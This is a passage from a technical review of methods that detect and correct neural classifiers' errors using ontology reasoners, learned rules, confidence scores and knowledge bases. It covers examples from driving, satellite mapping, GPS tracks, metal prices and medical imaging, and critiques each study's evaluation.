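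The example of the 1,000 images illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. Suppose we use the reasoner with independent errors, and the classifier has low confidence in 200 images, which include 60 of its 100 mistakes. Suppose also that the reasoner is equally reliable on these 200 images and the other 800.

| What a person reviews | Images reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, with the reasoner run only on low-confidence images | 82 | 54 |
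| All low-confidence images, with no reasoner | 200 | 60 |
| Alarms, with the reasoner run on every image | 270 | 90 |
| All low-confidence images, plus alarms on the rest | 388 | 96 |

About two thirds of the alarms from on-demand reasoning are real, compared with one third when the reasoner runs on everything. But on-demand reasoning can't find any of the 40 errors that the classifier made confidently. Running the reasoner on everything finds 36 of them, but it raises another 188 alarms, of which 152 are false. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a confident mistake could do, and in a car the harm could be severe.

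Salay and Czarnecki assume that the network's probabilities are calibrated, but calibration doesn't show which confident labels are wrong. They acknowledge that some false positives would get through. One of their examples, an object that merely looks like a cyclist, would be caught only if the network had a BicycleRide class for which it could output an uncertain probability. They also cite Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who had earlier proposed a similar two-part design and warned of systematic misperceptions that cause no surprise and so never trigger the slower process.

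The reasoner in this design is also not very independent of the classifier. It sends its questions to other neural classifiers that work from the same processed image, so a distortion that misled the first classifier may mislead them too. The table's assumption that the reasoner does as well on low-confidence images as on others is probably generous, because those images are the most likely to be hard for both the reasoner and the classifier. The paper is a proposal with no experiment, so it has no measured rates to replace the invented ones.

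### Rules learned from a classifier's errors

*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) measures how well rules learned from a classifier's past mistakes detect errors. The classifiers give each image a coarse label and a fine one, such as "tank" and "T-72". One rule flags the label "tank" unless the fine label is one of six tank models. The program wasn't given this hierarchy, but learned from the training data which combinations went with errors.

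The rules could also use the outputs of other networks, including weaker classifiers trained on the same images and yes-or-no classifiers for single labels. For example, a rule might flag the label "tank" because a second network had labelled the image as artillery.

To choose the conditions for each label, the program looked for the set that maximised

real alarms / (all alarms + all errors)

This ratio is half the F1 score for detecting errors, so maximising one maximises the other. For the 1,000 images, the reasoner with independent errors has an F1 of 2 × 90 / (270 + 100), or 49 per cent, and the one with shared errors has an F1 of 36 per cent. The program adds conditions one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the fewest extra alarms per extra error caught, and then keeps the best set it found.

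Kricheli and colleagues compared their rules with an earlier rule-learning method designed for precision, and with a second neural network of the same design as the classifier, retrained to predict the classifier's errors. They report F1 and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct labels not flagged.

| Images | Measure | Second network | Earlier rules | New rules |
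|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | Balanced accuracy | 80.1% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| | F1 | 80.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | Balanced accuracy | 72.9% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| | F1 | 69.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| 36 OpenImage classes | Balanced accuracy | 64.8% | 59.9% | 66.6% |
| | F1 | 63.7% | 46.5% | 65.8% |

The new rules scored highest every time, but the F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how common errors are. The OpenImage classifier got the fine label wrong on 42 per cent of its test images. Flagging every image would therefore score an F1 of at least 59 per cent, so the new rules' 65.8 looks modest, and the earlier rules did worse than flagging everything. The ImageNet classifier was wrong on only about 14 per cent of images, where flagging everything would score about 25 per cent, so 77.8 is a much better result. That score and the balanced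 accuracy together imply that the rules flagged roughly 70 per cent of the errors and only about 2 per cent of the correctly labelled images.

Most of this detection probably came from the other networks whose outputs the rules could use, rather than from contradictions between a classifier's own labels. The ImageNet classifier's coarse and fine labels contradicted each other on 25 of 2,100 test images, while its fine label was wrong on about 300, so a perfect check for contradictions would have caught at most about 8 per cent of the errors. The corresponding limits are about 17 per cent for the military vehicles and 7 per cent for OpenImage. The comparison with a second network was not quite fair, because the rules could use several networks and the baseline had only one.

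The group then retrained the classifiers with a penalty for breaking the learned rules about coarse and fine labels. Accuracy on the fine labels rose from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent for military vehicles, from 57.7 to 60.1 per cent for OpenImage, and from 85.8 to 86.3 per cent for ImageNet, where the gain amounts to about 11 more correct images. Contradictions became rarer in all three datasets but did not disappear. Because these gains came from using the rules in retraining, they don't show what the rules can do beside an unchanged classifier.

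Two later papers apply error rules to several networks at once without retraining any of them. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of recall that Shakarian and colleagues' formula describes. If one network's label for an object is withdrawn, another network's label may replace it. The program decides which networks to trust for which classes, keeping as many labels as it can while limiting how many objects have two conflicting labels. On simulated aerial images in bad weather, this raised F1 by about 13.6 per cent relative to the best single network.

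Their rules used hand-written clues, such as whether a supposed pedestrian is standing on a street or whether an object is an unusual size for its class. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced these clues with each network's own internal features. For each class, a program stores three typical feature patterns from the training images. A small statistical model then uses a new object's distances to all these patterns to estimate how likely its label is to be wrong.

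The F1 scores with this method were within 0.002 of those with the hand-written clues. The clues about streets and sizes seem to have added almost nothing to what a program could learn from the features, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that domain knowledge will expose errors the network can't. But the test used only a few simple clues for four classes, not a full ontology, and the images came from a simulator.

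On images without deliberate tampering, the full method also scored within 0.005 F1 of a majority vote among the six networks. The absolute scores are probably too high, because Leiva and colleagues first removed every detection that matched no real object. That step needs the correct answers, which a system in use wouldn't have.

### Confidence thresholds and second networks

Kricheli and colleagues did not include a plain confidence threshold among their baselines. Such a threshold would flag every label scored below, say, 0.8. It is the obvious alternative to a reasoner because it needs no ontology or extracted facts and very little computing, and it is surprisingly hard to outperform.

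Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with more elaborate methods on six image collections, including microscope slides and photographs of wild animals. They used each method to rank the classifier's labels from most to least trustworthy, and withdrew labels from the bottom up. They then averaged the error rate among the remaining labels over all cut-offs. A low average means the classifier makes few errors and the method ranks them near the bottom.

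No method from the literature beat the largest softmax score across the full range of tests. ConfidNet, an added network trained to predict whether the classifier is right, had an average error rate of 14.3 per cent on the wildlife photographs, compared with 6.2 per cent for the softmax score. It did better on the microscope slides, at 0.5 per cent against 1.0, so a test on the slides alone would have favoured ConfidNet.

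They also found that very confident scores can round to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which makes it impossible to rank them. Avoiding the rounding raised one network's AUROC from 85.9 to 94.9 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A reasoner could therefore appear to beat a confidence threshold because of a rounding error.

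AUROC gives a rough idea of how good a reasoner has to be. An alarm is a score with only two values, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. The reasoner with independent errors flags 90 per cent of the wrong labels and passes 80 per cent of the correct ones, so its AUROC is 85 per cent. The reasoner with shared errors has an AUROC of 68 per cent. On ordinary test images, Jaeger and colleagues measured AUROCs between 80 and 96 per cent for the plain softmax score across twelve combinations of network and dataset. This comparison is inconclusive because it crosses datasets and includes an invented reasoner. Still, a reasoner with an accuracy of 80 per cent may well be no better than the softmax score, which the classifier already provides, even if the reasoner's errors are completely independent.

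The other natural alternative to a reasoner is a second network. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists training several networks from different starting points and combining them as an established way to decide when a classifier should abstain. Such networks learn from the same images and probably share more errors with the classifier than a reasoner would, but they are also usually more accurate. Suppose a second network is right on 920 of the 1,000 images, including 50 of the classifier's 100 mistakes, and repeats 40 of the others. It raises 90 alarms, of which 60 are real. It finds fewer errors than the independent reasoner, but more than the reasoner with shared errors, and with half as many alarms.

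A reasoner is useful if it catches errors that the classifier's confidence score misses, even if it doesn't beat the score overall. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied whether signals taken from inside the classifier do this. In their main comparison, on three networks, only one of 18 existing alternatives ranked errors better than the largest softmax score, and it did so on two of the networks.

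Besides the confidence score, a second signal of error is how far an image's internal features are from those of correctly classified training images. When this signal was used alone, comparing the image only with images of the predicted class, instead of with all images, improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When it was combined with the confidence score, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points because the score already contained most of the same information.

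Their own detector removes the main patterns in the features, which largely separate the classes, and scores how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. On altered and unusual images, combining this score with the classifier's confidence raised AUROC from 85.4 to 85.5 per cent for one network and from 83.2 to 84.1 for a weaker one. The gains were small, but the combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions on their main measure. The detector cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

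These results are a reason for caution about reasoners that take their facts from the classifier's own features, since those facts may largely repeat the confidence score. If the network cannot distinguish a photograph of a covered yard from one of a hall, the photograph will probably have the typical features of a hall as well as a high score. A separate detector, a height measurement or a map might still contradict the label. The strongest argument for a parallel reasoner is therefore that it could catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence, and the best evidence would be a count of such errors that it catches.

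That comparison still seems to be missing. It would need one frozen classifier, a set of independently labelled images and a fixed number of reviews, such as the 270 in the first example. Researchers could use those reviews to check the reasoner's alarms, the 270 labels with the lowest confidence, or cases where a second network disagrees, and count the errors found each way. Errors found only by the reasoner would show what the ontology adds.

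## Correcting labels without retraining

Ruling out a label seldom shows which one is right. Even when a reasoner identifies what is there, its answer may not be usable as a replacement label. "Shadow", for example, wasn't among the satellite classifier's labels.

The reasoner in the example of the 1,000 images produces a label for every image, so a system could use the reasoner's label whenever the two differ. If the errors are independent, the labels differ, and so raise an alarm, on 270 images. The reasoner is right on 80 of them, the classifier on 180, and neither on 10. Using the reasoner's label every time gains 80 correct labels and loses 180, so the number of correct labels falls from 900 to 800. This is the reasoner's own score, because the system now always outputs the reasoner's label and the classifier has no effect on the result.

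### When overruling pays

Overruling the classifier can still help with some alarms. Suppose the classifier has labelled all 1,000 images "outdoor warehouse", and 40 of the alarms arose because a separate sensor detected a ceiling. The reasoner labels these 40 "indoor warehouse" and is right on 28. The classifier is right on 8, which show covered yards, and neither is right on the other 4, which show workshops. Overruling the classifier on only these 40 gains 28 correct labels and loses 8, bringing the total correct to 920. On the remaining 230 alarms, the reasoner is right on 52 and the classifier on 172, so the system should keep the classifier's labels.

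More generally, take a group of n alarms, and let r be the share on which the reasoner is right and c the share on which the classifier is right. Because the two labels differ, at most one can be right. Overruling the whole group therefore changes the number of correct labels by

n × (r − c)

which is 40 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 20 in this case. Overruling pays only where the reasoner is likelier to be right than the classifier.

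Overruling the classifier can reduce the number of correct labels even when most of the alarms are real. In another group of 40 alarms, the classifier might be right on 12, the reasoner on 8 and neither on 20. Then 70 per cent of the alarms are real, but overruling would cause a net loss of 4 correct labels. The reasoner doesn't have to be right most of the time, since an r of 0.4 is enough if c is 0.3. With only two possible labels, one of the two answers must be right, so overruling increases the number of correct labels whenever more than half of the alarms are real.

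To estimate r and c, an engineer needs examples of that kind of alarm, each recorded with its correct label. Recording only whether the classifier was wrong gives c but not r. Images on which the classifier and reasoner agree aren't needed, because overruling doesn't affect them. The system must also be able to recognise that kind of alarm without knowing the correct label, for example from the axiom that raised the alarm or the two labels in dispute.

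Forty alarms are enough here because the difference is large. The reasoner is right on 28 of the 36 cases where either is right. If the two were equally likely to be right, a result at least this favourable to the reasoner would occur about once in 1,700 tries. With ten alarms in the same proportions (7 where the reasoner is right, 2 where the classifier is right and 1 where neither is), the chance would be about 9 per cent. An engineer who tried twenty groups of that size should expect nearly two to look this good by luck, so the choice needs to be confirmed on new cases.

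### A limit on reclassification

Shakarian and colleagues prove a theorem about when relabelling lowers precision. In their example, a model gives each car a make and a country. If it outputs both "Toyota" and "US", at least one label is probably wrong, and a rule might change "Toyota" to "Dodge". The theorem compares two quantities: the share of these relabelled cars that really are Dodges, and the precision of the model's existing "Dodge" labels. If the first is no higher than the second, relabelling can't raise the precision of "Dodge", and will usually lower it. (The formula printed with the example concerns how often the model predicts "Dodge", whereas the theorem concerns how often the car is one.)

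The result follows from averaging. If a class has N labels with precision P, and a rule adds m labels of which a share r are right, the new precision is

(N × P + m × r) / (N + m)

which always lies between P and r.

Shakarian and colleagues also explain why good corrections are hard to find. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the cars it labels both "Toyota" and "US", and 40 per cent of them are Toyotas, 35 per cent Dodges and 25 per cent Fords. A well-trained model chooses "Toyota", the most likely make. That label is wrong 60 per cent of the time, so the alarm is useful, but changing the label to "Dodge" would make it wrong 65 per cent of the time. Only further evidence can improve on the model's choice, and a parallel reasoner might have some, for instance if a separate detector has found a badge on the car.

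The theorem is about the precision of the class that receives the labels, and total accuracy can change in the opposite direction. Suppose 200 images are already labeled "indoor warehouse", 180 of them correctly, and the system then moves the 40 disputed images into that class.

| Label | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor warehouse | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 892 of 960 (92.9%) |
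| Indoor warehouse | 180 of 200 (90%) | 208 of 240 (86.7%) |
| Both | 1,080 of 1,200 (90%) | 1,100 of 1,200 (91.7%) |

The precision of "indoor warehouse" falls because only 70 per cent of the new labels are right, compared with 90 per cent of the old ones. But the system now has 20 more correct labels, and it finds 28 more indoor warehouses.

Judging a correction rule by the precision of the class it assigns can also let through a harmful rule. If that class has a precision of 30 per cent, a rule that is right 35 per cent of the time will raise that precision. But if the classifier was right on 60 per cent of the cases the rule relabels, total accuracy falls.

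### Rules that relabel journeys

In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023), Xi, Scaria and colleagues tested learned correction rules on GPS tracks. Neural networks labelled each track as walking, cycling, bus, driving or train. A detection rule changed a label to "unknown" if its conditions were met, and a correction rule could then assign a new one. The conditions came from a yes-or-no network for each mode of travel and from a check for unusually high speed. The team learned the rules from the networks' training data and left the networks unchanged.

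They tested a convolutional network (CNN), a network that adds recurrent layers for sequences (LRCN), and a version of LRCN with an attention mechanism.

| Network | Errors detected | Alarms that were real | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 78.0% | 99.6% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCN with attention | 94.1% | 99.9% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| CNN | 98.2% | 98.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

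The rules were much better at detecting errors than at correcting them. If both sets of figures come from the same test tracks, the rules for LRCN detected errors on about 20 per cent of all tracks, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. For the CNN, the rules detected nearly every error, but accuracy didn't change.

Shakarian and colleagues note that correction did little for recall in this study, and point out that it had five classes, so a wrong label leaves four alternatives. The learning program may also have been too strict, since it discards any correction that isn't right more often on the training data than the receiving class's existing labels. This is the comparison in the theorem, and it would have discarded the rule for the 40 warehouse alarms.

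Correction did better when the networks lacked some of the labels. Xi and colleagues trained them without any walking or driving tracks and tested them on data that included both. Rules learned from the same limited data couldn't assign the missing labels, but detection alone improved accuracy by 6.4 to 8.5 per cent. When the team also gave the rule learner 20 per cent of the samples from the missing classes, accuracy reached about 65 per cent, an improvement of 17 to 18 per cent. This fits the overruling rule, because a network with no label for walking is wrong on every walking track, so c is zero there and almost any informed correction helps.

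### Rules that combine several networks

In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a two-class problem. Their networks used daily prices to predict whether a metal's price would spike the next day. They counted a price as a spike if it was more than two standard deviations from its recent 20-day average.

The rules worked in one direction. If the main network predicted no spike but certain other networks predicted one, the system changed the answer to "spike". The team trained on the first 60 per cent of each price series and tested on the rest. These are the results for the network with the best F1 score on each metal:

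| Metal | Precision without rules | With rules | Recall without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Copper | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Magnesium | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Nickel | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

For cobalt, these figures imply that for every 100 real spikes, the rules found about 20 more and added about 7 false ones. The other networks were therefore right in roughly three quarters of the cases where they overruled the main one. For magnesium the margin was narrower, with about 14 more real spikes found and about 9 false ones added.

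The rules did not improve some very cautious networks. One cobalt network still had a precision of 0.94 and found only 19 per cent of the spikes after the rules were applied. Any correction probably had to be right about 94 per cent of the time to avoid lowering that precision, and no rule was accurate enough. A rule that was right 80 per cent of the time would have lowered precision but found many of the missing spikes and raised total accuracy.

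The two studies differ in more than the number of classes, so they don't establish that correction works with two classes and fails with five. Lee and colleagues had far more networks to draw on and measured recall for one class, while Xi and colleagues measured overall accuracy. The metal study also provides little evidence about reasoners, because its rules contain no knowledge of metals or markets. When the team removed the other convolutional networks from the cobalt rules, recall dropped by 19 per cent, so much of the gain came from combining similar networks. The team compared the rules with single networks but not with a simple vote. In Leiva and colleagues' study, a simple vote nearly matched the consistency-based method on untampered images.

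### Repairing the outlines of cells

In microscopy, programs can use explicit knowledge to repair the outlines of cells. In *Mereotopological Correction of Segmentation Errors in Histological Imaging*, Randell, Galton and colleagues (2017) separately outlined the nuclei and cell bodies in images of stained human cancer cells, using conventional image processing rather than neural networks. Each nucleus should lie inside its cell body, but many of the outlines only partly overlapped. The team detected these cases with a version of RCC-8 adapted to pixels.

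One image had 548 nuclei and 1,012 regions of cell body. In 308 pairs, the nucleus lay inside the cell body, as the rule requires, but in 490 it stuck out. The program merged the affected cell bodies and divided them again around the nuclei, which reduced the 490 violations to 8. It could remove the remaining 8 by adding the protruding part of the nucleus to the cell body. These counts measure whether the labels follow the rule, not whether they are accurate.

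The rule also doesn't determine the repair. For one cell, Randell and colleagues show four:

- shrink the nucleus in five steps
- expand the cell body in six steps
- add the protruding part of the nucleus to the cell body
- cut the protruding part off the nucleus.

All four repairs satisfy the rule, but they give nuclei and cells of different sizes. If a nucleus overlaps two cell bodies, the program can split it or assign it to one of them, so even the number of nuclei depends on the repair.

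To decide which of the two conflicting answers was more likely to be right, the team relied on the additional fact that nuclei vary less in shape and size than whole cells do. They therefore trusted the outlines of the nuclei and redrew the cell bodies. They based this judgment on general knowledge of cells rather than a count of past errors.

*Reconstructing the Forest of Lineage Trees of Diverse Bacterial Communities* (2017) describes a similar choice in analyzing films of dividing bacteria. A dividing cell should produce two sisters, so a cell without a sister signals an error. The program may have merged two cells in the current frame or split one cell in two in an earlier frame. The method uses the lone cell's age to decide which explanation to try, and tries the merge if the cell has existed for at least three frames.

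Later studies continued to repair outlines after segmentation. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge to Improve Microscopy Image Segmentation with Lifted Multicuts* (2019) simulated perfect detection of wrongly merged brain cells to study correction separately. *3D Cell Oversegmentation Correction via Geo-Wasserstein Divergence* (2025) uses the expectation that a cell's cross-section widens and then narrows from top to bottom. If the width fluctuates instead, the program may join two pieces into one cell. *NeuroRefiner* (2026) replaces fixed rules with an AI model that compares a neuron's outline with the original images and writes instructions for repairing the outline. The images give the model evidence for a new answer that the outlines alone may not provide.

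Measuring the outlines' accuracy requires a reference to compare them with. *Automated noninvasive epithelial cell counting in phase contrast microscopy images* used the same pixel-based logic as Randell and colleagues, but compared its outlines with nuclei in a separate fluorescent image of the same culture. A similar comparison before and after a repair would show whether the repair had made the outlines more accurate.

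### Using anatomy to select a region

SimpleMind, an open-source system for medical images, uses a knowledge base to select among a neural network's proposals. In the kidney scan example in *SimpleMind* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown, 2023), a network proposes regions that might be kidneys, and the knowledge base states that kidneys lie 5 to 10 cm to either side of the spine, at about the same height, and don't overlap bone. A program then selects the region on each side that best fits this description. This can remove a stray patch of another organ, but it can't recover a kidney that the network missed.

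The average Dice score, which measures how much an outline overlaps the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.878 to 0.881. That is practically no change, given a standard deviation of about 0.14 across scans. Choi and colleagues put more weight on the Hausdorff distance, which is large if an outline includes a region far from the real organ. They report a substantial reduction, but the printed averages are 46.4 mm with the knowledge base and 30.7 mm without it. Unless they swapped the two figures, the knowledge base increased this error.

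On ten prostate scans, the Dice score rose from 81.8 per cent with a single neural network to 84.2 per cent with SimpleMind. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because SimpleMind also combined several specialised networks. An earlier technical report, *SimpleMind Adds Thinking to Deep Neural Networks* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown, 2022), gives the same score for ten scans used to choose the system's settings. If these are the same ten scans, the improvement on new patients may be smaller.

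### Withholding, generalising and referring

When the reasoner has no good enough replacement for a label, the system can withhold the label. SimpleMind does this when it checks breathing tubes on chest X-rays. The tip of the tube should be 3 to 7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. The system locates the carina in two ways, and if the results don't match, it reports that it can't identify the carina reliably. Withholding the label keeps a wrong position from being passed to later steps, but the doctor still has to find the carina.

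On the 40 warehouse alarms, withholding removes 32 wrong labels and 8 correct ones, while overruling gives 28 right labels and 12 wrong ones. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong label is. If a right label is worth 1, a blank 0 and a wrong label −k, withholding is worth 0 and overruling is worth 28 − 12k, so overruling is better only if k is below about 2.3.

The system could also assign a more general class that covers both labels, such as "warehouse" here. That label is right for 36 of the 40 images and wrong for the 4 workshops. If a correct general label is worth half as much as a correct specific one, and a wrong general label does as much harm as a wrong specific one, the total is 18 − 4k. Overruling is then best if k is below 1.25, the general label is best if k is between 1.25 and 4.5, and leaving the label blank is best if k is above 4.5.

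An ontology is useful here because it records which broader classes include both labels. But the nearest class that includes both "road" and "water" may be too general to be useful on a map. The broader class must also cover every label in dispute. For the car labelled both "Toyota" and "US", "car" is a safe choice, but "American car" isn't, because the country may be the mistake.

A person who reviews a case can supply the right label, but the review takes time. In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024), a pathologist examined and corrected a network's outlines on 19 images, which would be hard to do for thousands. *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* (2017) reduces the work by having people only accept or reject a proposed repair to an outline of brain tissue. There were still too many possible wrongly merged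 cells to inspect, so people saw only the more likely ones. Rejecting a proposal leaves the original outline in place, even if it is wrong.

In the breathing-tube test, the system raised an alert on 320 of 512 X-rays, either because it judged the tube misplaced or because it found no tube. Of these alerts, 265 were right. The number of alerts is high partly because 227 of the X-rays had no tube. A doctor who looked only at the alerts would skip the other 192 X-rays and miss 4 that should have had an alert.

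For the 1,000 images, the main choices compare as follows, if the reviewer is always right:

| Response to the 270 alarms | Right | Wrong | No label | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the classifier's labels | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrule all 270 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrule the 40 | 920 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold all 270 | 720 | 10 | 270 | 0 |
| Overrule the 40, withhold 230 | 748 | 22 | 230 | 0 |
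| Overrule the 40, refer 230 | 978 | 22 | 0 | 230 |
| Refer all 270 | 990 | 10 | 0 | 270 |

Automatically overruling the 40 saves 40 reviews but leaves 12 more wrong labels than referring everything. Nobody routinely checks those 40, so if the sensor starts registering awnings as ceilings, the system will keep replacing correct labels. Sending a few of the overruled cases to the reviewer each month would keep the estimates of r and c up to date.

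## What changes when findings are sent back to the classifier

An unchanged classifier will repeat its errors on the next batch of images, however well another system detects or corrects them. In 2019, Alirezaie and colleagues tried to prevent this by turning the findings of their reasoner, which they call a "semantic referee", about satellite images into extra input and retraining the network on it.

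### How the semantic referee works

A colour image consists of three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The team's classifier, a type of network called a U-Net that labels every pixel, takes six. The three extra channels carry the reasoner's findings, and in the first round they contain only zeros. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The network labels the pixels, and a program groups them into regions. Each region gets the most common label among its pixels. Its certainty is the average probability that the network gives that label across the region.
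2. The system treats every region with a certainty below 70 per cent as suspect.
3. A program works out how each suspect region relates to its neighbours. The reasoner then looks for an explanation, such as a shadow, and for violations of the constraints on buildings and railroads.
4. The system writes the findings into the three extra channels, pixel by pixel.
5. The team retrains the network on all six channels and starts again. They stop when accuracy on a validation set, held back from training, no longer improves.

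| Extra channel | Values |
|---|---|
| Shadow | 1 for shadow, −1 for no shadow, 0 for no opinion |
| Elevation | 2 for high, 1 for medium, 0 for low, −1 for uncertain |
| Inconsistency | 1 for an uncertain region that violates a constraint, otherwise 0 |

A new image goes through the same number of rounds as the training images did, so the reasoner is still needed after training. It influences the final label through both the network's weights and its input.

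The training labels still come from the official map. The findings are only inputs, so the network can learn to ignore a channel that doesn't help. The journal's guest editors, reviewing Alirezaie and colleagues' paper, asked whether the method enriches the data rather than improving the classifier. It seems more accurate to say that it enriches the data.

The findings may also be less accurate on new images than on the training images, because the reasoner works from the network's own map and networks usually label their training images better than new ones. The network could then learn to rely too heavily on the extra channels.

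### Accuracy with and without the reasoner

Overall accuracy rose on all three datasets. UC Merced is a public collection of aerial photographs from the United States.

| Training images | Without the reasoner | With the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 81.4% | 86.7% |
| Boden | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| UC Merced | 77.5% | 83.3% |

The first two rows are labeled with the city that supplied the training images. The test images for both rows apparently came from both cities, since weighting each class's accuracy by its share of the combined land cover in the two test areas gives almost exactly these totals.

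The gains were uneven. These are the results for the network trained on Stockholm:

| Land cover | Labelled correctly, without → with | Labelled "road", without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 66.4% → 86.4% | 66.4% → 86.4% |
| Vegetation | 88.8% → 84.2% | 4.6% → 12.9% |
| Building | 92.5% → 90.6% | 5.7% → 8.1% |
| Water | 88.7% → 95.3% | 5.8% → 2.4% |
| Railroad | 43.0% → 48.8% | 21.5% → 37.3% |

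The share of roads that the network found rose by 20 percentage points, but the network also labelled more vegetation, buildings and railroads as roads. With the two test areas combined, precision for roads fell from about 84 to 79 per cent. That would probably be acceptable to someone who wants a complete map of the roads, but perhaps not if each road on the map has to be reliable.

Alirezaie and colleagues suggest that results for vegetation got worse because the class includes both trees and lawns, so height does little to identify it. Something similar may apply to railroads. They are about as flat as roads, so shadow and elevation channels do little to help the network distinguish the two.

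The network trained on Boden had seen few buildings, few railroads and little water, and it improved most on these three. Its accuracy rose from 75.4 to 92.3 per cent for buildings, from 18.4 to 35.8 per cent for railroads and from 73.6 to 94.1 per cent for water. On UC Merced, the share of car pixels labelled as airplanes fell from 25.6 to 0.2 per cent, which makes sense because the team had added a rule about size. But accuracy for bare ground fell from 81.8 to 75.2 per cent.

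### Estimated and measured elevation

The team had height measurements for the two Swedish cities, so they could compare the reasoner's elevation estimates with them. They trained one network on colour images plus the estimates and another on colour images plus the measurements, and tested both on Stockholm.

| Land cover | Estimated elevation | Measured elevation |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 74.2% | 69.8% |
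| Road | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Building | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| Water | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| Railroad | 42.1% | 54.9% |
| Mean, as published | 80.64% | 82.79% |

The published means differ from the plain averages of the five classes, which are 73.9 per cent with the reasoner and 77.1 per cent with measured elevation. Measured elevation is ahead by two or three points on either calculation. Alirezaie and colleagues conclude that the reasoner is a viable substitute where no height data exist.

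Testing that conclusion would require a third network trained on colour alone, which the comparison lacks. The Stockholm network without a reasoner scored 81.4 per cent across both cities, and networks did better on their own city than on the other. It therefore probably scored at least 81.4 per cent on Stockholm, compared with 80.64 per cent with estimated elevation. The estimates alone may have added nothing, although the two figures may not be calculated in the same way.

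An anonymous reviewer of the second version of Alirezaie and colleagues' paper raised the related objection that engineers can add elevation to the input without a reasoner. The team would therefore have to show that the gain came from findings that do require a reasoner. The published paper does not report separate results for the shadow and inconsistency channels.

### The missing comparison

The experiment compares a system that has a reasoner with one that has none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sending findings back to the classifier. To measure that effect, the team would also have had to freeze the first-round network and apply the same findings directly to its labels. They didn't do this, so we don't know how much of the 5.3-point gain for Stockholm required retraining.

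The journal published its reviews of *Improving Image Classification for Geospatial Data using a Semantic Referee*, a 2018 draft by Alirezaie, Längkvist and colleagues. One reviewer asked how much accuracy would improve if the reasoner corrected the labels in the first round. Another, Derek Doran, who had worked on the 2017 DL-Learner experiments, wondered why the referee couldn't simply tell the user to ignore the network on uncertain patches.

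The published paper gives two reasons for not correcting labels directly. The team ultimately aimed to learn about the spatial features of regions, with the reasoner automating a supervisor's role. The reasoner's conclusions are also uncertain, and it may produce several candidate labels for a region.

The second reason is a real difficulty. If an uncertain region touches a building, the constraints exclude water and railroad but leave vegetation, road and another building. A retrained network can combine this partial finding with the colours in the image. The experiment was still possible, though, since a system could give the region whichever remaining label the frozen network scored highest. That would need no retraining and would have shown how much the constraints alone could achieve.

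Michael Cochez and Rezaul Karim, who reviewed the same draft together, were concerned about training time. In that version, the first round took 72 hours and each later round took another 24. They wrote that if the later rounds continued from the first, a fair comparison would give the network without a reasoner the same total training time. The published version used a different network that took about 3 hours to train, and training stopped when validation accuracy levelled off, so extra time is less likely to explain the gain. Retraining a network for the same number of rounds with empty channels would have shown whether it did.

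### Adding direct correction

Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2020), in *Collaboratively boosting data-driven deep learning and knowledge-guided ontological reasoning for semantic segmentation*, came closer to the missing comparison. They criticise the semantic referee because its reasoning never changes a label directly and because it infers shadows and heights from a map that still contains the network's mistakes. For example, if the network labels a grey roof as road, the reasoner may record low ground there and reinforce the mistake in the next round.

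Their system corrects the map first. It takes regions with a certainty below 70 per cent and applies nine rules. Six replace the label of a region surrounded by particular other classes, so a patch of water surrounded by vegetation becomes vegetation. The other three apply when an expected neighbour is missing. For example, if a region labelled as a car touches no pavement, it takes the most common class among its reliable neighbours. The system then derives shadows and heights from the corrected map and retrains the network on them.

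These rules always give a single answer, but they treat unusual arrangements as mistakes. A real pond in the middle of a park, or a car parked on a lawn, would disappear from the map if the network gave it low confidence.

| Version | UC Merced | Potsdam |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net alone | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Semantic referee | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| Li and colleagues' retrained network | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| The same network, with rules applied to its labels | 85.9% | 85.5% |

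The last step, correction by rule, changes no weights. Applied after feedback, it still raised accuracy by 2.2 points on UC Merced and 0.9 on Potsdam, a collection of aerial images of a German city. The network had already learned from the reasoner's findings, so some of the errors that the rules could have fixed were probably gone. The rules might have raised accuracy more on the plain U-Net, or less if poor labels around a suspect region misled them. Li and colleagues don't report testing the rules on the plain U-Net.

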